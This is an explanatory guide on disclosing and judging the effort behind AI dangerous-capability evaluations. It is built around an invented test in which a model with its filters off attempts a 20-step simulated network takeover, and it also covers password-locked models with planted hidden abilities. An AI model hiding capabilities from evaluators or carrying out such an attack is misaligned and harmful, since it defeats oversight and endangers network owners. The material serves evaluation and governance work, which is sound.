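> In 60 attempts, the model never completed the 20-step attack needed to take over a simulated company network. It completed 10 steps on average, and might complete the attack with a larger computing budget or further training. Three full-time staff tested the final checkpoint for 5 days (5, 6 and 11–13 March 2026), or 15 person-days, after 3 days with an earlier checkpoint. They had two more working days for analysis. Each attempt used the highest reasoning setting and could run for up to 12 hours and 20 million tokens, including cached text. Attempts cost $20 each on average, which the company paid, but it did not pay our staff. The average number of steps rose from 8 at 10 million tokens to 10 at 20 million. We did not test larger budgets, so we do not know where it would level off. The company turned off its safety filters and let us read the model's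 full reasoning, where we found no refusals. It did not provide a helpful-only version, token probabilities, activations or weights, and it refused our request to fine-tune the model on security grounds. The model could run code and use common network-attack tools, but had no internet access. We spent 80 hours on prompts and the harness, and tried 14 versions on separate practice networks. Results were still improving when we stopped to leave time for the final runs. In 34 attempts, the model ran out of tokens while making progress. A broken tool blocked 6, and the model got stuck in the other 20. Leaving out the 6 blocked attempts, the success rate under these conditions could be as high as 5.4% (95% confidence). We have withheld the prompts, the network design and the run logs, none of which would change our conclusion. A government institute holds them and can check these figures.

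Nobody could use this text to attack a network, and it's still short enough to fit on a page. The weak version goes wrong in almost every phrase:

- "An independent evaluator" hides the fact that the company paid for the compute. The Canadian piece asks evaluators to disclose such relationships.
- "Extensively tested" could describe 15 person-days or 500. The evaluator may sincerely think the work was extensive, since 60 long attempts produce a great deal to read. A number lets readers decide for themselves.
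- "The model" would be just as true if the staff had tested only the earlier checkpoint.
- "Ability to carry out cyberattacks" covers far more than the evaluator tested. The staff learned how the model performs on one kind of network, and nothing about whether it can write convincing scam emails or find unknown flaws in software.
- "Industry-standard methods" conceals the refused request to fine-tune. This may be the most serious omission, because the evaluator names further training as one of two things that might have changed the result. The phrase also gives no clue that the prompts were still getting better when time ran out.
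- "No evidence of dangerous capabilities" is misleading, since the model got halfway through the attack. The strong version puts this next to the failures.
- "Judged the model safe" reports a judgement the evaluator was in no position to make. The strong version makes no claim about safety.

The strong version also lets readers calculate the cost per success, which would be about $370 at a success rate of 5.4%.

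A company that expects few people to read all seven paragraphs should quote the first one in full and point readers to the rest. The first paragraph avoids technical terms because members of the International Network agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the key parts of a report.

### Records that support the figures

A precise number can be as false as a vague one, so someone outside the evaluation should be able to check it.

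| Figure | Record that supports it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days on the final checkpoint | Access logs with times and model versions | Company and evaluator |
| 15 person-days; 80 hours of prompting | Timesheets; dated changes to prompts and code | Evaluator |
| 60 attempts of up to 20 million tokens | Run logs; usage records | Evaluator; company |
| $20 per attempt | Billing or credit records | Company |
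| 14 versions | Version history of the harness and prompts | Evaluator |
| Refused request to fine-tune | The written request and reply | Company and evaluator |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in the test environment. If another model graded the answers, they should keep its logs too. They should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details.

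The records are most useful together. In the invented evaluation, 34 of the 60 attempts used all 20 million tokens, so the usage records for the final runs should total at least 680 million tokens and can't exceed 1.2 billion, the limit for all 60. The total bill was $1,200, so the average price must be between $1.00 and about $1.76 per million tokens, which an inspector can compare with the company's prices. The company let the evaluator run ten attempts at a time, so the final runs could have taken up to 72 hours, in six batches of up to 12 hours each. Unless many attempts ended early, the access logs should include overnight or weekend use.

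Staff hours are the hardest figure to verify. People can easily overstate their hours on timesheets, even without meaning to deceive, and a long gap between two versions of a prompt could be time spent reading carefully or time away from work. Dated code changes at least show that work took place on the days the evaluator claims. An inspector should put more trust in the number of versions and attempts, because these leave records.

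A third party should also check the published figures, because the company and the evaluator both look better if the testing sounds thorough. Each holds records that the other can't easily alter, so a government institute or a second evaluator could compare the two sets and publish a short attestation, such as: "We compared the run logs with the company's billing records and reread 15 of the 60 failed attempts. The published figures are accurate, and we would have classified one failure differently." This would take a few days and require no new access to the model.

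Technology can't yet replace that inspection. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of technical mechanisms for governing AI, looked at three vendors that offer tools for reporting evaluation results. None of them cryptographically signs the results, so readers have to trust that whoever produced the report was honest and left nothing out. An evaluator can partly address this itself by publishing a hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. Inspectors could then confirm that the logs they receive a year later are the ones that existed when the statement came out.

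A hash wouldn't reveal runs that the evaluator left out of the logs. An evaluator might have made 100 attempts, seen a few succeed and logged only 60 of the failures. The bill is a better safeguard against this, because every run costs money whether or not anyone reports it. This check works only if the evaluator also labels its debugging and practice runs, so that the costs of the labelled runs add up to the total the company charged.

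## Judge a statement from its account of effort

Readers who can't inspect an evaluator's logs or bills have to estimate the detection rate from the published statement.

### A reading procedure

1. Identify the claim. OpenAI considers reports most useful when they specify which claim the evaluator set out to test and share the evidence that the result is valid. Try to put the claim into one sentence that names the checkpoint, the task and the kind of attacker. If the text is too vague for that, assume the narrowest claim the tests could support.
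2. Find the five items: time, compute, model access, tools and prompting labour. They may be in an appendix, or in the evaluator's own report rather than the developer's summary.
3. Treat a missing item as unknown. Don't assume that the evaluator did the usual amount of work, or that it did none. Work out the range the text allows, and check whether the conclusion would still hold at the low end.
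4. Compare the effort with what the relevant actor could apply in people, time, money and access.
5. Look for a plateau check. Find out whether scores were still rising with more tokens, and whether the last few changes to the prompts or harness still helped.
6. Compare the result with those of other evaluators of the same model, and with what people have got the model to do since its release.

In the full statement from the invented evaluation, the claim is that the final checkpoint never took over one simulated company network in 60 attempts, but might do so with more compute or training. The statement covers all five items, but the evaluator doesn't mention whether the staff had any security experience or whether the network existed before access began, so a reader should allow for either answer.

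The fourth step affects the judgment most. Counting both checkpoints and the analysis days, three people worked for ten days, or six person-weeks. The attackers described in the EU code, ten professionals working for perhaps three months, would put in about 130 person-weeks. The evaluator put in less than 5% of that, and both the token curve and the prompt scores were still rising when it stopped. Six person-weeks is, however, well above what a lone amateur could put in over a few free weekends.

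A reader might therefore guess that the search had a 20–50% chance of finding what the professionals could bring out, and an 80–90% chance of finding what the amateur could. By Bayes' rule, a search that found nothing would lower a 30% prior to 18–26% for the professionals and 4–8% for the amateur. These detection rates are guesses, but writing them down shows which facts the conclusion depends on.

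The sixth step is often impossible because nobody else has published a result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public evaluation results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores chance variation, so some of the differences may mean little. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that results are hard to compare because evaluators lack technical standards and so design their studies differently.

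When two evaluators disagree about a capability, the higher score is usually the better lower bound, provided the successes are genuine. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks. On part of the benchmark, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, but METR had already measured the same model at 0.51. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in the test may explain some of the gap. A reader who knew only Anthropic's figure would still have underestimated what the model could do.

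After release, users may document successes that the evaluator missed. A lack of such reports is weak evidence that the evaluator missed nothing, because someone who gets a model to help with a serious crime is unlikely to publish the result.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three weeks of access", with no working days | The evaluator rounded the figure | Outages, set-up or an older checkpoint took up much of the time | Dates and person-days for each checkpoint |
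| A right such as fine-tuning, with no mention of its use | The evaluator used it but left out the details | Nobody had the time or expertise to use it | The number of training runs and their results |
| "State-of-the-art elicitation", with no figures | The developer is repeating the EU code's wording and keeps the figures in a confidential report | Nobody recorded the effort | Token budget, harness, staff hours, and a score on a test with a known baseline |
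| A strong conclusion beside a short window | The test was very easy, or the judgement rests on knowledge of earlier models | The evaluator mistook a brief search for a thorough one | A sentence on what the confidence rests on |
| A result "below the threshold", with no threshold | The threshold is sensitive | Nobody set one before seeing the result | The score that would have changed the conclusion, and when someone chose it |

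The last of these is common. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they studied gave concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. They suggest that developers publish examples of results that would indicate more risk, without binding themselves to them.

AI Lab Watch criticises OpenAI on the same point. OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly on the grounds that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not stated what score would be sufficient. OpenAI may have had a good answer, since such challenges are narrower than real attacks, but readers had no threshold to check its reasoning against.

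### How much published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Only 7 specified the resources the testers had, such as their level of access, compute or time, and all 7 gave minimal detail, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Although 18 of the 20 discussed the limitations of the work at least briefly, readers could seldom tell how much limited resources had constrained the testing.

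Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and six company policies. Only two required or recommended reporting the access and resources that auditors had, and neither was a company policy. One was the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice.

The larger study by Reuel and colleagues used a narrower measure, whether a result comes with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the cap on the model's output and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. For agent tests, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

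| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results that lacked at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results that lacked the cap on output | 95.6% |
| Agent results that lacked the plan and the run limits | 100% |
| Basic settings that developers filled in, where an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark | 0.0% |
| Basic settings that the outsiders filled in for the same pairings | 16.6% |

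These figures probably overstate the problem for evaluation statements. The database draws heavily on leaderboards and standard benchmarks, where people often post little more than a score, and it may miss details that a developer published only in a long report. The comparison between developers and outsiders covers just 180 pairings. But a missing run limit matters most for agents, and none of the agent results reported one.

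More careful reports were uneven too. By Reed and colleagues' count, OpenAI's report on o3 met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable STREAM items on one biology test and 8 of 22 on another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19. All these reports date from spring 2025, and practice may have improved since.

Evals-Consensus sought agreement on better evaluation practice using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as in effect a preregistered protocol, with participants from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. According to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the resulting guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and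 reporting evaluations, and individuals and organisations worldwide signed a statement supporting it. The June digest's summary includes no specific recommendation on elicitation or on disclosing time and compute, so a reader who sees "we followed the consensus guidance" should still look for the five items.

Careful and careless teams alike often omit effort figures from their reports, so an omission reveals little about any one evaluator. If disclosure becomes normal, an omission will be more suspicious, because evaluators with good figures will have reason to publish them.

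### Has later testing overturned a null result?

There appears to be no well-documented case in which an evaluator certified that a model lacked a dangerous capability and later elicitation showed that the same model had it. In some cases, however, better elicitation overturned the evidence for such a conclusion.

In the clearest case, recounted by AI Lab Watch, Meta treated low scores on its cybersecurity tests as ruling out dangerous abilities. Other researchers then repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch accepts that Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but the tests gave Meta no good reason to believe it.

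Google DeepMind provides a weaker example. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. This was mainly a change in what DeepMind measured, but the second score would matter more to a developer that can run the model many times and pick the best result.

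AI Lab Watch is a critic of the companies and describes its examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The lack of a clear case in which a null result was later overturned isn't very reassuring either. Evaluators rarely get paid to retest an old model, and they may have lost access to the checkpoint. If a user finds the missing capability after release, the developer can also point out that the released version differed from the tested one. Evaluators could look for such cases by rerunning the tests behind last year's null results with this year's harnesses and token budgets, wherever the old model is still available.

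### Effort is not skill

An unskilled team can work for a month and miss what a skilled one would find in a day. Taylor and colleagues' blind test allowed 160 person-hours before any training. That figure would have looked respectable in a statement, but most of the team's answers were wrong.

Effort figures are still useful because they show the limits on what even a skilled team could have done. The best expert can't repair a broken harness after access has ended, or see an answer that a filter removed. But a statement is much stronger if the evaluator also tests its own skill, which it can do in two practical ways.

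Comparing results with a known score takes fewer resources. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends this for companies that keep their harnesses private. The company can run the same model in the most powerful relevant public harness, or run its own harness on a benchmark with an established baseline. Such a check can catch gaps like the one on RE-Bench, where Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.6 was about 41% of the one METR had already obtained. That gap should have prompted a search for the cause before anyone relied on low scores for a newer model.

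The other way is to ask the evaluator to recover a capability that someone has planted, as in the experiments with password-locked models. An outside party could hide an ability in ten models, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the evaluator finds. This measures the detection rate directly, though not very precisely. If the evaluator finds all ten, the lowest detection rate reasonably compatible with that result is:

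d^10 = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 74%

The test also has to resemble the real evaluation. Most outsiders can plant abilities only in models with open weights, and success there may not carry over to a larger closed model with unfamiliar tools. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. A failure is easier to interpret than a success. If a team can't find a planted ability, readers should give little weight to its null results on similar tasks.

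### Evaluators can pad the figures

Once readers reward large numbers, evaluators will have a reason to produce them. In the invented evaluation, the staff could have made 600 attempts with the same prompt instead of 60. If all 600 had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have fallen from 4.9% to 0.5%, which looks more impressive. But the new bound would apply only to that prompt, harness and token budget, and the money would have been better spent trying other prompts, harnesses and budgets. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting can encourage gaming.

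The best way to judge reported effort is to ask what it changed. If an evaluator reports 400 hours of prompting, readers should look for the starting and final scores and the number of substantially different approaches tried. Useful work usually improves the score or rules out an explanation for the failures, such as a broken tool. If the score never changed, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may have kept repeating similar approaches. A test with a known baseline can help distinguish these cases.

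Readers should put more trust in scores that levelled off under several different elicitation methods than in a large number of hours, because timesheets are the easiest record to pad.

### Small evaluators can look worse than they are

A team of two specialists may have better tasks and more relevant experience than a team of ten, but its statement will contain smaller numbers. If readers rank evaluators by person-days, they will favour large organisations and the developers themselves.

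A reader should judge effort partly against the claim it supports. Two people working for a week can easily do enough to show that a model gives dangerous answers to simple prompts. A small team's size should count heavily against it only when it claims that a capability is absent. Even then, the team may be able to point to something that made up for the lack of hours, such as a set of tasks it had already tested on earlier models or a good result on planted capabilities.

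A more serious problem is that honest evaluators can look worse than secretive ones. A small evaluator that admits to five days of testing invites criticism, while a rival that writes only "extensive testing" may escape it. If readers treat missing items as unknown, the rival loses most of this advantage, because "extensive testing" could mean five days or fewer. Staufer and colleagues applied a similar principle when scoring reports. They graded disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report that stated it had no review process, and justified this, could get full marks for that item.

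### Disclosure can cost an evaluator time and goodwill

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from evaluators who have little to spare, especially small organisations and those with tight deadlines. One of the ten experts they interviewed said that resources, including time, are hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Reconstructing the hours afterwards will be even harder.

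An evaluation team can avoid most of the work of reporting its effort by keeping the record as it goes. The February digest describes PrepEval, a protocol for planning evaluations whose completed checklist also serves as the documentation. The amount of detail can also vary with the stakes. The digest summarises an article in *Science* by experts from the EU AI Office and elsewhere, who argue that an evaluation should be suitable and necessary for its purpose before anyone weighs its burden against its effectiveness. The same reasoning suggests that every statement should give dates, token budgets and access, and that a full history of prompts is needed only where a major decision depends on a null result.

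Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to deal with. Two interviewees pointed out that developers grant access to their closed models voluntarily. An evaluator may fear that it won't be invited back if it writes "the company refused our request to fine-tune the model", so it could leave the sentence out or never make the request.

A standard list of items helps because an evaluator that fills in the same form for every developer isn't singling anyone out. Several of the experts wanted advance guidance on time frames, which would spare each evaluator from negotiating them alone. Neither measure protects an evaluator from losing a developer to a less demanding evaluator next time.

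Legislation could reduce that risk. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Those developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but they will still have some power over the auditors they commission, and a compliance audit need not include a new search for dangerous capabilities. Until a regulator sets the terms of access, readers should check whether the evaluator listed what it asked for and didn't get. Without such a list, they shouldn't assume that the developer granted every request.
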